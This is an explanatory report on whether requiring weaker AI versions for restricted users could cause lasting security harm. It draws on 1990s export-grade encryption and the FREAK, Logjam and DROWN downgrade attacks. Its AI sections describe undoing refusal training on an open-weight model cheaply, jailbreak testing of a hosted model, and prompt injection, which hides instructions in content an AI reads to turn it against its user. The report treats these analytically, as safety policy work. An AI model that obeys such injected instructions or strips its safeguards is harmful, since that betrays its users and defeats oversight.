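# Could mandated weaker AI versions for restricted users create lasting security harms?

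## What a weaker tier is, and why export-grade encryption is the precedent

A weaker tier is a version of a product that its maker has deliberately made less capable, or more restricted, for one group of users. In the 1990s, United States export rules in effect required one for encryption software. Software makers could sell strong encryption at home, but they had to give foreign customers a deliberately weakened version, known as export-grade encryption. Since April 2026, access to the most capable AI models has been divided in a similar way. A few organisations get the full version, while everyone else gets a restricted one or has to wait. The question is whether a rule requiring weaker AI models for restricted users (people who cannot have the stronger version because of their nationality, location, employer or lack of vetting) could cause security damage that outlasts the rule.

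The encryption rules raise the question of lasting harm because they targeted foreigners but ended up exposing people they weren't aimed at. Washington relaxed the rules in the late 1990s, yet in 2015 and 2016 researchers showed three times within a year that leftover support for the weak encryption still let attackers into ordinary web traffic. When the first of these flaws became public, Princeton CITP's *FREAK Attack* (2015), a post from the university's technology policy centre, put the share of popular websites at risk at about 12%, including American Express and the US government's jobs site. The public website of the National Security Agency (NSA), which had helped to keep exported encryption weak in the 1990s, was also vulnerable.

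### How two computers agree on a key

When a browser opens a secure connection to a website, it has usually never dealt with that site's server before, so the two must agree on an encryption method and a secret key while strangers may be listening. They do this in a short exchange of messages called the handshake. TLS (Transport Layer Security), the successor to a 1990s protocol named SSL, now sets the rules for this exchange.

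Cloudflare's *What happens in a TLS handshake?* describes the older form of the exchange, which is the relevant one here. The browser first sends a random number and a list of the cipher suites it supports, each a named set of encryption methods that two computers can agree to use for a connection. The server picks one suite and replies with its choice, its own random number and a certificate, which contains the server's public key and is signed by an outside authority. The browser checks the signature to be sure it has reached the real site. It then generates another random string, encrypts it with the server's public key and sends it to the server, which alone holds the private key that can decrypt it. Both computers now have the same two random numbers and the same string, and each uses them to calculate the same session keys, which encrypt everything that follows. In a common alternative,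 Diffie-Hellman key exchange, each side sends the other a value and both calculate the shared secret separately, so the secret never crosses the network.

The list lets an old browser and a new server connect as long as they have one suite in common. But the connection is only as strong as the suite they settle on. In a downgrade attack, an attacker on the network between two parties interferes to make them use a weaker method than both could have used. The current standard, *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026), includes resistance to downgrade attacks as a design goal of the handshake. The export rules put weak suites on the list. According to the blog Cryptography Engineering (2016), the designers of an early version of SSL had to include export-grade suites with session keys of only 40 bits.

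Key length is the size in bits of the secret that protects a message. A 40-bit key is one of 2^40 possible numbers, roughly 1.1 trillion, and an attacker with no better method can try them all. Each extra bit doubles the work, so a 128-bit key, an ordinary length today, has about 3 × 10^26 times as many possibilities as a 40-bit one. DROWN Attack, the researchers' page on the 2016 flaw, describes trying all 2^40 possibilities as a moderately large computation that graphics chips can do cheaply.

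Key lengths for public keys and for Diffie-Hellman are on a different scale. The attacker solves a mathematical problem, such as factoring a large number, instead of guessing the key, and the problem has shortcuts. These keys must therefore be much longer to give the same protection, and the 512-bit keys that export-grade suites allowed are far weaker than a 128-bit key that an attacker has to guess. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, the 2015 paper by Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues on the second of the three flaws, estimated that going from 1,024 to 2,048 bits makes the main part of an attack on Diffie-Hellman about a billion times harder.

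### Models, safeguards and vetted access

A current AI model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it responds to any input. Training a leading model is very expensive, but copying the finished weights costs almost nothing. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, so it matters a great deal where they are kept.

A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, and users reach it over the internet without having its weights. An open-weight model's weights can be downloaded by anyone. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, write that after releasing a hosted model, the provider can watch for abuse, limit how much a customer uses, cut a customer off, update the safeguards or retire the model. The provider can do none of this to a downloaded copy. Open-weight models "come with no undo button", as *Beyond the Binary*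 (2026) puts it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the lag between advanced open-weight models and the best proprietary ones at only several months.

Developers try to stop misuse in two ways. First, they train the model to refuse dangerous requests, which builds the safeguard into its weights. This training is easy to undo on an open-weight model. Toh and Jain review an experiment in which researchers undid it on a large version of Meta's Llama 2 for under $200 of computing. Second, developers put a safeguard classifier around the model, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. The classifier is dependable only on a hosted model, because anyone running downloaded weights can leave it out.

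Claude Fable 5, which the US company Anthropic launched in June 2026, has classifiers that can flag a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an apparent attempt to copy the model's abilities into a competitor. When they do, Anthropic has a fallback model, the older and less capable Claude Opus 4.8, answer instead, and tells the user so.

People try to get round such barriers with jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Anthropic reported that outside testers, paid for results, found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 in more than 1,000 hours, but that the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief trial. The company did not expect ever to rule out universal jailbreaks. It said it aimed to make them so slow and costly that it could catch them before anyone used them at scale.

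Classifiers block some people who have good reasons for asking. Providers usually address this with vetted access, which gives a stronger or less restricted version to users whose identity and purpose have been checked. Alongside Fable 5, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. It planned a different exemption for biologists, with the biology and chemistry safeguards lifted but the cybersecurity ones still on. The same person can therefore be restricted in one subject and not in another.

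### Three restrictions that are easy to confuse

"Restricting" a model can mean giving people no access, a less capable model, or the same model behind stricter safeguards. These restrictions have different security consequences, but news reports and policy proposals tend to treat them as one thing.

The bluntest restriction is no access at all. In June 2026, the US government told Anthropic to keep Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from all foreign nationals, and the company responded by shutting both off for every customer, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig noted that Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available. This is probably typical. Someone who loses the best model seldom goes without AI and more often switches to the next best one, from the same company or another.

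A less capable model has different weights, which lack the stronger ability. A jailbreak can get past such a model's refusals, but it cannot extract a skill that training never produced. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explained that Anthropic chose Opus 4.8 as the fallback because it lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests sent to it. Toh and Jain propose that regulators sort AI systems into three levels. The lowest, for education, would be "deliberately capability-bounded" and open to anybody, even anonymously. Export-grade encryption is also a weaker tier in this sense, because a 40-bit cipher has no strong cipher hidden inside it.

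A weaker tier can be the same model with stricter safeguards, in which case the model keeps its full ability. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, and by Anthropic's early figures more than 95% of Fable sessions never triggered the fallback, so for most purposes the public had the same model as vetted users. Only a filter separates restricted users from the stronger version, so they get that version immediately if the filter fails. Anthropic conceded that the filter would also sometimes block too much, which gives harmless requests a weaker answer.

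Real products mix these methods. A single conversation with Fable 5 could switch back and forth between the strong model with safeguards and a less capable one. According to *Behold Mythos!*, a report from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Fable 5 also gave degraded answers to questions about building cutting-edge AI, which is closer to weakening the model itself than to blocking it.

Neither 2026 example quite matches the encryption case, though. Anthropic chose to put the safeguards on Fable 5, and the June order was a ban that did not require a weaker version. The 1990s rules combined a legal requirement with a weak product that shipped to customers, and this report is about the effects that combination could have on AI.

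### Weakening a protection and weakening an ability

Encryption protects messages, and shortening the key makes them easier for every eavesdropper to read without benefiting the user. According to Adrian and colleagues, the export limits were meant to allow only keys that the NSA alone could break, but two decades of better algorithms and faster computers brought those keys within reach of attackers with far fewer resources. Shorter keys could only make the messages less secure, though one can argue that the intelligence gained was worth it.

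AI restrictions mostly weaken an ability, and the same ability can serve defenders or attackers. A model that is good at finding software flaws helps a hospital's security staff fix a flaw, but it also helps an extortionist exploit it. Anthropic called much of its own models' advanced use "dual use" because the same request, in the same words, can be beneficial from a professional and dangerous from a malicious actor.

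The effect could therefore go either way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines the offence-defence balance as the relative advantage between attackers and defenders in a given domain. A rule should tilt that balance towards defence if it keeps a model mainly from attackers, and towards offence if it keeps the model mainly from defenders. Which happens depends on who the restricted users are and what they turn to instead, neither of which mattered much for a 40-bit key. This is the largest difference between the two cases, so the history of encryption is not enough to predict the effect for AI.

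A weaker model may also leave its user less protected. People now let AI models read their email, browse the web and act on what they find there, which exposes them to prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material the AI reads to make it act against its user. Resistance to such instructions protects the user and hinders only the attacker. If less capable models turn out to resist less well, then forcing someone to use one weakens that protection, which makes the comparison with encryption much closer.

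### What counts as lasting

A harm is lasting here if it continues after the rule has ended or after the reason for the rule has gone. The encryption case meets the first condition, because the discoveries of 2015 and 2016 came well over a decade after the rules were relaxed. An AI rule could meet the second while still in force. Suppose a government keeps a model from unvetted users because of its hacking skill, and some months later an open-weight model with the same skill appears. The reason for the rule has gone, because attackers can download the new model, but security staff who depend on the hosted service would still be getting the weaker version.

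The definition excludes much real harm. If a company loses a good model for a month, falls behind on its security fixes and then catches up, the harm is temporary. But if it missed a flaw in widely used software during that month, and the flaw remains for years, the harm is lasting even though the rule was brief.

"Harm" also has to include exposure, meaning a weakness that attackers could use, whether or not anyone can show that they did. In March 2016, the DROWN researchers found that a third of all secure web servers were open to their attack, and they had no reason to believe anyone had exploited it before they published. If we counted only proven thefts, we would have to call that episode harmless. The same definition should apply to AI, though a demonstrated weakness is poorer evidence than a demonstrated loss.

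How long a weakened version stays in use depends a good deal on who holds the copies. Export-grade suites survived in software on machines that its developers did not control. Downloaded open-weight models also run on such machines, while hosted models do not. Toh and Jain's lowest tier would be open-weight, and so impossible to recall. They accept this because, they argue, a weak model can do little damage even with its safeguards removed. That argument addresses misuse of the weak model but not the danger encryption users faced, which was still relying on something weak after everyone had forgotten why it was there.

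## How a rule for foreign buyers put weak encryption into everyone's software

Into the 1990s, United States law treated encryption as a military good. The State Department controlled it through the Munitions List, and until 1983 a company needed an individual licence for each cryptographic export. According to *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a National Research Council study for Congress, the commercial market had been small until the 1970s and the most advanced techniques were classified. Licensing each sale was workable for that market, but impractical for software that shops sold in large numbers and that anyone could soon download.

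In 1992 the Software Publishers Association, a trade group, agreed with the government on a way to export mass-market programs with weak encryption. These programs could move to the Commerce Department's list of dual-use goods, where officials reviewed a product once and then generally allowed its export. The encryption had to use RC2 or RC4, two ciphers from the company RSA Data Security, with a 40-bit key. If the program exchanged keys by a public-key method such as RSA, the key for that method could have at most 512 bits. The program also could not let users or other software change these limits. The State Department checked the encryption by sending the maker a sample text and a random key, then comparing the encrypted result with the correct output.

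The National Research Council's committee looked for an analytical basis for the 40-bit figure, found none, and thought it was most likely a political compromise. The detailed conditions first appeared in a State Department newsletter, and the department could change them without public comment. They entered the published regulations only in December 1996, in the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996), under which software that met them would get a decision within seven working days.

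### What the government wanted

US intelligence agencies read foreign communications, and strong encryption stops them. Senior officials told the committee that they expected to lose much of this ability in the long run whatever they did. The export controls were meant to delay that loss and to let the government see what software makers were developing, since exporters had to submit their products for review. In 1996 President Clinton added a law-enforcement reason, saying that criminal organisations abroad could use American encryption to threaten people in the United States.

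This aim explains why officials worried so much about ordinary software. The National Research Council described their reasoning in its account of PGP, a free email encryption program whose author was under criminal investigation until January 1996. Officials reasoned that a couple of copies abroad posed no plausible threat to national security, but 20 million might. A spy who wanted strong encryption could probably find some, but officials hoped to keep it from being on by default in products everybody used.

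The US government also made exceptions where it thought security mattered more. It allowed encryption of any strength in software meant only for banking or money transactions, because it accepted that the world's financial system needed protecting. US-controlled companies abroad could generally get licences for strong encryption too, though firms complained of long delays.

### What 40 bits were worth

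In July 1995 Hal Finney, a programmer on a mailing list for cryptography enthusiasts, posted a recording of an encrypted Netscape session and challenged readers to break it. The browser had used 40-bit RC4 to encrypt an order form with an invented name and address. Damien Doligez, a researcher at the French institute INRIA, tried keys on about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers at three institutions. He found the right one after eight days, having searched a little more than half of the possibilities. Another group had found it about two hours earlier.

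Netscape's reply was partly reasonable. Each session had its own key, so reading another message would take another eight days on the same machines. *WhiSSLing in the Dark* (1995), a news report on the break, included the company's estimate that this would cost about $10,000 a message. There were much cheaper ways to steal a credit card number, as Doligez agreed. But the cost of breaking the encryption was bound to fall while the legal limit stayed the same. Later that August, volunteers pooling their computers over the internet broke a second challenge in under 32 hours. In January 1996, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology broke the encryption in eight days on a single $83,000 graphics computer, at a computing cost of $584.

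That computer tested about 830,000 keys a second, which gives a feel for what extra bits buy:

- Trying every 40-bit key takes 15 days.
- Trying every 56-bit key takes 2^16, or 65,536, times as long, which is about 2,700 years.
- Trying every 128-bit key takes about 10^25 years. A billion computers, each a billion times faster, would still need some 13 million years.

The average search takes half as long, which hardly matters in the last case. A student could therefore read a message encrypted by the export version of Netscape's browser in about a week, while nobody could read one encrypted by the domestic version by guessing the key. The browser also had a flaw that the export rules did not cause and longer keys would not have fixed. It chose its random numbers badly, which allowed Ian Goldberg and David Wagner to find session keys within hours on one workstation in September 1995.

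### How the weak version spread

The export rule did not legally restrict Americans, who could buy encryption of any strength. Netscape sold its browser in a box with strong encryption, but the version it offered over the internet had to use export-grade encryption because people abroad could download it. Downloading was far more convenient than going to a shop, and the National Research Council found that the weak version was much more widely used in the United States than the strong one.

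Other companies sold one version to everybody. Writing a second edition with longer keys cost relatively little, but marketing, manufacturing and supporting two editions cost much more. American technology companies made about half their sales abroad, so a strong edition for the home market alone often wasn't worth the expense. Microsoft was shipping Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit module, which American customers could replace with a stronger one, though the committee expected that many wouldn't. It concluded that the controls pushed large software makers towards a "lowest common denominator" that would pass export review and still sell at home.

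The weak encryption also became part of the shared standard. Netscape designed SSL, and the export version of its browser could make secure connections only with the protocol's weaker export cipher suites. TLS 1.0, which succeeded SSL in 1999, kept those suites.

People with the strong software also needed the weak suites. An American shop that wanted foreign customers had to run a server that accepted export-grade connections, and an American browser had to support them to reach a foreign site running export server software. Netscape's boxed browser supported 40-bit RC4 along with three stronger options, and normally used 128-bit encryption with American servers. The FREAK, Logjam and DROWN flaws of 2015 and 2016 showed that keeping the weak suites available was dangerous even when both sides supported strong encryption. It must have seemed harmless earlier, because computers were supposed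 to use the weak suites only when one side had nothing better.

The committee's more immediate worry was the messages American firms exchanged with foreign customers and partners. Export controls made those messages the weakest point in a company's security, which is where someone trying to steal its information would look. An American company with strong encryption at headquarters could still lose its secrets this way, even if nobody attacked the handshake.

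### Strong encryption for approved banks

The exemption for banking software didn't help banks whose customers used ordinary browsers, because browsers aren't made only for banking. By 1997 banks wanted to offer accounts over the web. In June, Microsoft (1997) announced that the government had licensed it to provide 128-bit encryption between banks worldwide and their customers, using a method it called Server Gated Cryptography. Netscape received a similar approval for its own method, Step-Up.

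Both companies put strong encryption into the export browser but left it switched off. A bank could unlock it with a special certificate. The browser first offered only its export suites, and the bank's server replied with the certificate. If the browser recognised it as the special kind, it restarted the handshake and offered 128-bit suites. Foreign customers didn't need a licence, or even a new program if they already had a suitable browser. *Netscape, 128-bit export* (1997), the company's announcement, named VeriSign as the issuer of the certificates. *Understanding Server Gated Cryptography* explains that issuers had to agree by contract to give the certificates only to authorised users such as financial institutions.

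This was an early form of vetted access, but the government approved the institution rather than the person using the browser. Someone in Lisbon could have a 128-bit connection to their bank and then a 40-bit connection to a bookshop.

The arrangement also meant that the weaker browser now included the stronger suites but kept them locked, whereas the original 40-bit browser had lacked them. Claude Fable 5 is similar in that it has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, behind a filter. The arrangement gave banks a reason to keep the weak suites too. A foreign customer's browser at first offered only those, so a server that refused them would never have had the chance to send its certificate.

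The certificates persisted after the government lifted most of the restrictions in January 2000. Microsoft's *Server-Gated Cryptography*, documentation for Windows Server 2003, still described the certificates as a way to give strong connections to people whose software lacked strong encryption.

### A key that only the NSA could shorten

The American edition of Lotus Notes, a program for email and shared documents, used 64-bit keys. In January 1996 Lotus got permission to export 64-bit encryption as well, on condition that the NSA could read part of each key.

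For each message, the export edition of Notes picked a random 64-bit key. It encrypted 24 of those bits with a public key supplied by the NSA and attached the result to the message as what Lotus called the Workfactor Reduction Field. The NSA could decrypt this field with its private key, so it had to guess only the other 40 bits. Anyone else had to guess all 64, about 16.8 million times as much work. The export and American editions could exchange messages, but Notes left the field out when both sides had the American edition.

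Lotus announced the arrangement in a press release and at a conference. Ray Ozzie, who had developed Notes, said the company had been "desperate enough to try to negotiate a short-term, pragmatic solution", according to a newspaper report summarised in the IEEE's *IBM to provide Lotus Notes Encryption Key to U.S. Government* (1996).

For foreign customers this was better than a 40-bit key, because a student with a fast computer could no longer read their messages. The government kept the access it wanted. But the added protection now depended on the NSA keeping one private key secret for years. If anyone had stolen that key, every message from the export edition would have dropped to 40-bit strength, including messages that eavesdroppers had recorded years before. There is no public evidence that this happened.

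### Could foreign buyers get strong encryption elsewhere?

Software companies argued that the limits were pointless because foreigners could buy strong encryption from someone else. To support the case, the security firm Trusted Information Systems kept a running survey. By March 1996 it had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide, including American ones, and judged the foreign products comparable in quality to the American ones. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) found that development abroad was still growing and had spread to more countries. *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016), which repeated the exercise, reports that the 1999 survey covered 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States.

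A count of products doesn't show that they worked, however. Trusted Information Systems had brochures for everything on its list but had obtained fewer than a tenth of the products. The National Research Council's committee read some of the foreign brochures and manuals and found that one British product accepted a key of a single character. Another manual suggested that a user named Bill might choose "billbum" as a key. Poor key handling can make even a well-designed cipher insecure. The committee saw no reason to think that American products of the same kind were any better.

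In January 1996 the government published its own study, by the Department of Commerce and the NSA (Department of Commerce, 1996). It found that foreign encryption products varied greatly in quality and that some gave less protection than advertised. It also found no foreign general-purpose software with built-in encryption, which seems to me the most telling result in the dispute.

 

Foreign buyers who knew they wanted strong encryption could get it as a separate product if they took the trouble to install it. But it wasn't easily available inside the browser or word processor they already used, where it would have protected people who never thought about encryption.

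Both sides were therefore partly right. The committee accepted that the controls had slowed the use of encryption worldwide, but noted that few Americans used encryption either, so lack of interest was probably part of the cause. It also found that some of the most important foreign targets of US intelligence already had encryption that could not be broken in practice. Major powers built their own encryption. The limits worked best on people who used the encryption included with their software, most of whom did not interest the NSA.

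### The rules loosen

The committee recommended making products with 56-bit encryption easy to export and raising the threshold as technology advanced. The government adopted the 56-bit threshold but attached conditions. In November 1996 President Clinton ordered civilian encryption moved from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's list. From the end of that year, companies could export 56-bit products if they committed to developing or marketing "key recovery", meaning encryption that officials with legal authority could undo without the user's knowledge. Companies had to renew the permission every six months, and the scheme was due to end in December 1998.

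The transfer could have made foreign competition a reason to lift the controls, because the law required officials to consider such competition for goods on the Commerce list. Executive Order 13026, published as Clinton's *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (1996), removed that requirement for encryption, though officials could still take foreign products into account. The order stated that exports could harm national security even where comparable foreign products existed, and that the government could not discuss the evidence publicly without revealing secrets.

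The main change came on 14 January 2000, when the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) allowed companies to export encryption of any key length to private buyers, generally after a technical review. Companies could also export retail products to governments. Restrictions remained on seven countries that the United States listed as supporters of terrorism, and on other sanctioned buyers. The general permission replaced the separate exceptions for banks, health organisations and online merchants.

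A company that already had approval for a weak product could lengthen the product's keys by sending the bureau a letter certifying that nothing else about the encryption had changed. The rule didn't require companies to do this, and it left the export suites in existing browsers and servers.

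## How strong connections were forced down to export-grade keys

In March 2015, an attack called FREAK showed that export-grade cipher suites, which had outlived the export rules, were still a threat. Specialists knew the suites remained, but few had worried about them. Cryptography Engineering's *Attack of the week* (2015) gives the usual reasons, all of which FREAK showed to be wrong. Because modern browsers no longer offered the suites, specialists assumed that no connection would use one. They also believed that almost no servers still accepted them, and that breaking a new 512-bit key for each connection would be too much trouble for an attacker. Two more attacks, Logjam and DROWN, followed within a year.

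TLS also had a safeguard against downgrade attacks. At the end of the handshake, each side sends the other a check value calculated from the secret they have just agreed on and all the handshake messages it has seen. If someone on the network has altered a message, the values don't match and the connection ends. But if an attacker can first push the two computers into a weak enough key exchange, the attacker can work out the secret quickly enough to forge the values, and neither side notices.

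### FREAK: a short key that browsers should have refused

In the ordinary RSA handshake, the browser encrypts a secret with the public key in the server's certificate. In the 1990s, the export rules capped keys used this way with foreign customers' browsers at 512 bits, so a server could not use a longer key for those connections. The export suites therefore added a message in which the server sent a temporary 512-bit public key, signed with its long key. The signature proved that the short key came from the right site but did not make it harder to break.

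A browser that has asked for ordinary RSA should never receive this extra message and should end the connection if it does. *A Messy State of the Union* (Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2017; first presented in 2015) found that several widely used TLS programs accepted the message anyway and used the short key instead of the long one. An attacker on the network could therefore pose to the server as an old export browser and pass the server's short key on to a modern browser. An attacker who broke that key could read and change everything sent over the connection, while the user still saw a secure connection to the right site.

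The researchers built a tool that sends handshake messages in the wrong order, omits some or repeats them, and records whether the software at the other end reports an error. They had not set out to study export encryption. They tested eight TLS libraries, the shared code that browsers and servers use for encryption, and found serious flaws in six. The TLS standard lists the correct sequence of messages for each kind of handshake, but programmers must work out how to combine the sequences in one program. When they reuse code between handshakes, the program can easily end up allowing a message in one kind of handshake that belongs only in another.

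FREAK therefore needed both the export rules, which led to the suites that supplied the short key, and a programming error, which made modern browsers accept it. The same tests also found equally serious errors unrelated to the rules. Java's TLS software, for instance, let a server skip the key exchange altogether, so an attacker could impersonate any website to it without breaking any encryption. Software this complicated would have had dangerous holes anyway, but the export suites added to the complexity. Some of the extra code remained even after the 2015 repairs. The OpenSSL library still allowed a browser to repeat its opening message, a feature kept for Server Gated Cryptography, the 1997 arrangement for banks.

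Servers made the attack much cheaper by reusing their short keys. Generating an RSA key takes some computation, so the Apache web server by default made one export key when it started and kept it until someone restarted it, often days later. An attacker could break the key in advance and then use it against every vulnerable browser whose traffic they could intercept. Nadia Heninger of the University of Pennsylvania broke several such keys on computers rented from Amazon, each in about 7.5 hours for $104. The team then demonstrated the attack by showing a vulnerable browser an altered version of the NSA's public website. Cryptography Engineering acknowledged that this wasn't really an attack on the NSA, which had outsourced its site to the company Akamai.

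Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015), at the University of Michigan, ran daily tests of every HTTPS server (one offering encrypted web connections) at a public internet address. On 3 March 2015, 26.3% of these servers accepted export-grade RSA. The share was 36.7% among the about 14 million servers with certificates that browsers trust, and 9.6% among the million most popular domains, slightly below the 12% that Princeton CITP gave when the flaw became public.

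Most of the vulnerable servers with trusted certificates seem to have belonged to content delivery networks, companies such as Akamai that host copies of other organisations' websites. So a few companies' settings had exposed a large part of the web, including the sites of the White House and the US tax authority and the FBI's page for public tips. Within about a week, the share of servers with trusted certificates that were vulnerable fell to 6.5%.

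The browser flaw was also more common than it first seemed. It affected Safari, Internet Explorer, Opera, the Android and BlackBerry browsers, and Chrome on Macs and Android phones. Firefox and Chrome for Windows did not have the flaw themselves, but some antivirus and advertising programs intercepted their connections and reintroduced it.

Ivan Ristić, a TLS specialist who had supplied data for the research, did not think that FREAK was a very big problem in practice. Entrust's *Is your SSL server vulnerable to a FREAK attack* (2015) quotes him as saying that an attacker needed many "ducks in a row": a server that accepted export suites and kept its key for a long time, a broken key, a vulnerable browser, and a position on the network between the browser and the server. These requirements are a good reason to doubt that criminals would have used FREAK against the general public, but they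 are less reassuring for someone whose attacker shares their Wi-Fi network, knows which site they use and has a day to prepare.

### Logjam: one computation for most of the vulnerable web

Logjam, an attack made public in May 2015, did the same to Diffie-Hellman, the other common way of agreeing on a key. In Diffie-Hellman, the two sides agree on two public numbers, a prime p and a second number g. Each side picks a secret number, raises g to that power, divides the result by p and sends the other side the remainder. Each then raises the number it received to the power of its own secret number, divides by p and takes the remainder. Both get the same result, which becomes the shared secret.

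Suppose p is 23 and g is 5. The browser picks 7 as its secret and computes 5^7, which is 78,125. Dividing that by 23 leaves a remainder of 17, so the browser sends 17. The server picks 3 and computes 5^3, which is 125 and leaves a remainder of 10, so it sends 10. The browser then works out 10^7 and the server 17^3. Both leave a remainder of 14 when divided by 23.

An eavesdropper sees 23, 5, 17 and 10. To work out the shared key, they have to find which power of 5 leaves a remainder of 17 when divided by 23, a problem known as the discrete logarithm. With numbers this small, they can write out all 22 possible powers and look up the answer. They can also reuse the table for every later connection with the same p and g, whatever secrets the two sides pick.

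A 512-bit prime is far too large for such a table, but the best known method, the number field sieve, also does most of its computation once per prime. It builds a database of logarithms for a large set of convenient numbers, then breaks each connection by relating the number sent over the network to entries in the database. Adrian and colleagues did this for the two most common 512-bit primes. The table gives the work for one of them, in core-hours (one processor core running for an hour).

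| Stage | How often | Time taken | Computing used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting up the problem | Once per prime | 3 hours | 7,600 core-hours |
| Collecting relations between numbers | Once per prime | 15 hours | 21,400 core-hours |
| Solving for the database of logarithms | Once per prime | 120 hours | 60,000 core-hours |
| Breaking one connection | Every time | About 70 seconds | About 10 minutes of one core |

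The preparation took about a week and used 89,000 core-hours. An attacker who wanted to break only one connection would need all of that computation for it. The total work would average about 89 core-hours per connection if the attacker broke a thousand, and about 15 core-minutes if the attacker broke a million, most of it for the final step.

These savings depended on servers sharing primes. TLS lets every server choose its own, but generating suitable primes takes effort, and engineers thought sharing was safe as long as both sides picked new secrets each time. Many versions of Apache came with the same 512-bit prime. Among popular websites that accepted export-grade Diffie-Hellman, 82% used that prime and another 10% used the default of an Apache add-on. The remaining 8% used 463 different primes. Mathematicians had long known that one computation could be reused for every connection that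 shared a prime, but according to Adrian and colleagues, most system builders had not realised this.

A single 512-bit Diffie-Hellman exchange is harder to break than a 512-bit RSA key, and breaking the RSA key took about four days on the computer the team used for the last step. But breaking an RSA key exposed only the server that used it, and only until that server restarted, while the work on Apache's prime exposed most of the vulnerable servers at once, for as long as they kept using the prime.

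Browsers accepted the short primes because of a flaw in the protocol. The server signs its Diffie-Hellman numbers, but the signature does not cover the name of the cipher suite, and an export-grade message looks like an ordinary one with a shorter prime. An attacker could therefore tell the server that the browser wanted an export suite, and tell the browser that the server had chosen an ordinary one. A browser that followed the standard would find a valid signature and continue the connection, unless its makers had set a minimum length for primes. None of the major browsers had a minimum high enough to stop the attack.

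The attacker still had to finish before the browser gave up, and most browsers would not normally wait 70 seconds. The researchers found that an attacker could keep some browsers waiting, and that some servers reused their numbers for hours, which gave the attacker more time. Some browsers also sent their first data before the handshake was complete, so an attacker could record it and decrypt it later.

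In March 2015, Adrian and colleagues adapted ZMap, a tool for scanning the whole internet, to offer export-grade Diffie-Hellman to servers at every public IPv4 address and, separately, at the million most popular domains. About 539,000 of those domains supported HTTPS, and 8.4% of these were vulnerable. Of the 14.3 million servers with trusted certificates, 3.4% (about 489,000) were vulnerable. Among email servers, 14.8% of those that pass on mail over encrypted connections were vulnerable, as were 8 to 9% of those from which people collect their mail.

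According to the paper, only 118 of the popular websites would have used a 512-bit prime in an ordinary connection, but a downgrade attack could make about 45,100 use one. Almost all of the exposed sites were therefore vulnerable through an option that a modern browser and the server would never have picked on their own. The option existed because of the export rules, and the protocol flaw let an attacker select it.

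Many servers also shared a few 1,024-bit primes. No export rule had required this, but it was risky too. Adrian and colleagues estimated that preparing to attack one of these primes would take about 6 million core-years, which they thought a government could manage with special chips. An eavesdropper who broke the prime most common among web servers could have read connections to 17.9% of the popular HTTPS sites without altering any messages. Breaking a second prime would have exposed about a quarter of servers using SSH, which administrators use to control machines remotely. It would also have exposed about two-thirds of servers for a common type of virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted link that companies often use to connect their offices.

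### DROWN: an old protocol that exposed new connections

SSL version 2 (SSLv2) came out in 1995, and researchers immediately found serious flaws in it. Version 3 replaced it the following year, but CIO's *New TLS decryption attack affects one in three servers* notes that SSLv2 was not officially retired until 2011. In 2016 many servers still accepted it, especially for email, on the theory that poor encryption was better than none. Up-to-date browsers never used SSLv2, so leaving it enabled on servers did not seem to endanger their users.

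*DROWN* (Aviram, Schinzel and colleagues, 2016) showed that export-grade encryption in SSLv2 could be used to decrypt modern TLS connections. Servers often used the same RSA key for both protocols. An attacker could record a TLS connection and send altered copies of its encrypted secret to the server over SSLv2. Each response revealed a little about the copy sent, and with enough responses the attacker could work out the original secret. Reading the responses required breaking SSLv2's encryption, which was feasible because the export suites used 40-bit keys.

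To decrypt one connection, the attacker had to record about 1,000 connections, connect to the server about 40,000 times and do about 2^50 steps of computation. This suited someone who wanted any customer's password better than someone targeting a particular person. *DROWN* (2016) reports that the computation, equivalent to about a thousand complete searches for a 40-bit key, took under eight hours on rented Amazon machines and cost $440. In 1996, half of one 40-bit search had cost the student who broke Netscape's export encryption $584.

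*DROWN* also describes a much faster version of the attack for servers that lacked certain earlier security fixes. It took a minute on a single processor, fast enough to interfere with a connection while it was still being set up. A minute is far too short to search for a 40-bit key on one processor, so this version must have depended on the unfixed errors and not on the export limit. A third version, against a newer protocol for web connections called QUIC, took 256 times as much computation as the main attack but would have let the attacker impersonate a server indefinitely.

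Internet-wide scans found that 33% of HTTPS servers were vulnerable to some form of DROWN, and 26% to the fast version. Many of them did not accept SSLv2 for web traffic. If a company used the same key for its website and a mail server that accepted SSLv2, an attacker could use the mail server to decrypt connections to the website. Including attacks through another service that shared the key, Aviram and colleagues counted 22% of HTTPS servers with trusted certificates as vulnerable.

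Users could protect themselves from FREAK and Logjam by updating their browsers, but that did not help against DROWN because the victim's browser never offered to use the weak protocol. An attacker could exploit a setting on a machine the victim had never contacted to read even the strongest connection that TLS 1.2, the latest version at the time, allowed with an RSA key.

The export rules contributed less to this attack than to FREAK. SSLv2 had design flaws that nobody had noticed in two decades, and operators chose to reuse keys between services. But the main version of the attack needed the 40-bit keys, because the attacker could not have read the server's answers by guessing 128-bit keys. Aviram and colleagues concluded that SSLv2, besides being weak, was "actively harmful" to TLS.

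### The falling cost of breaking short keys

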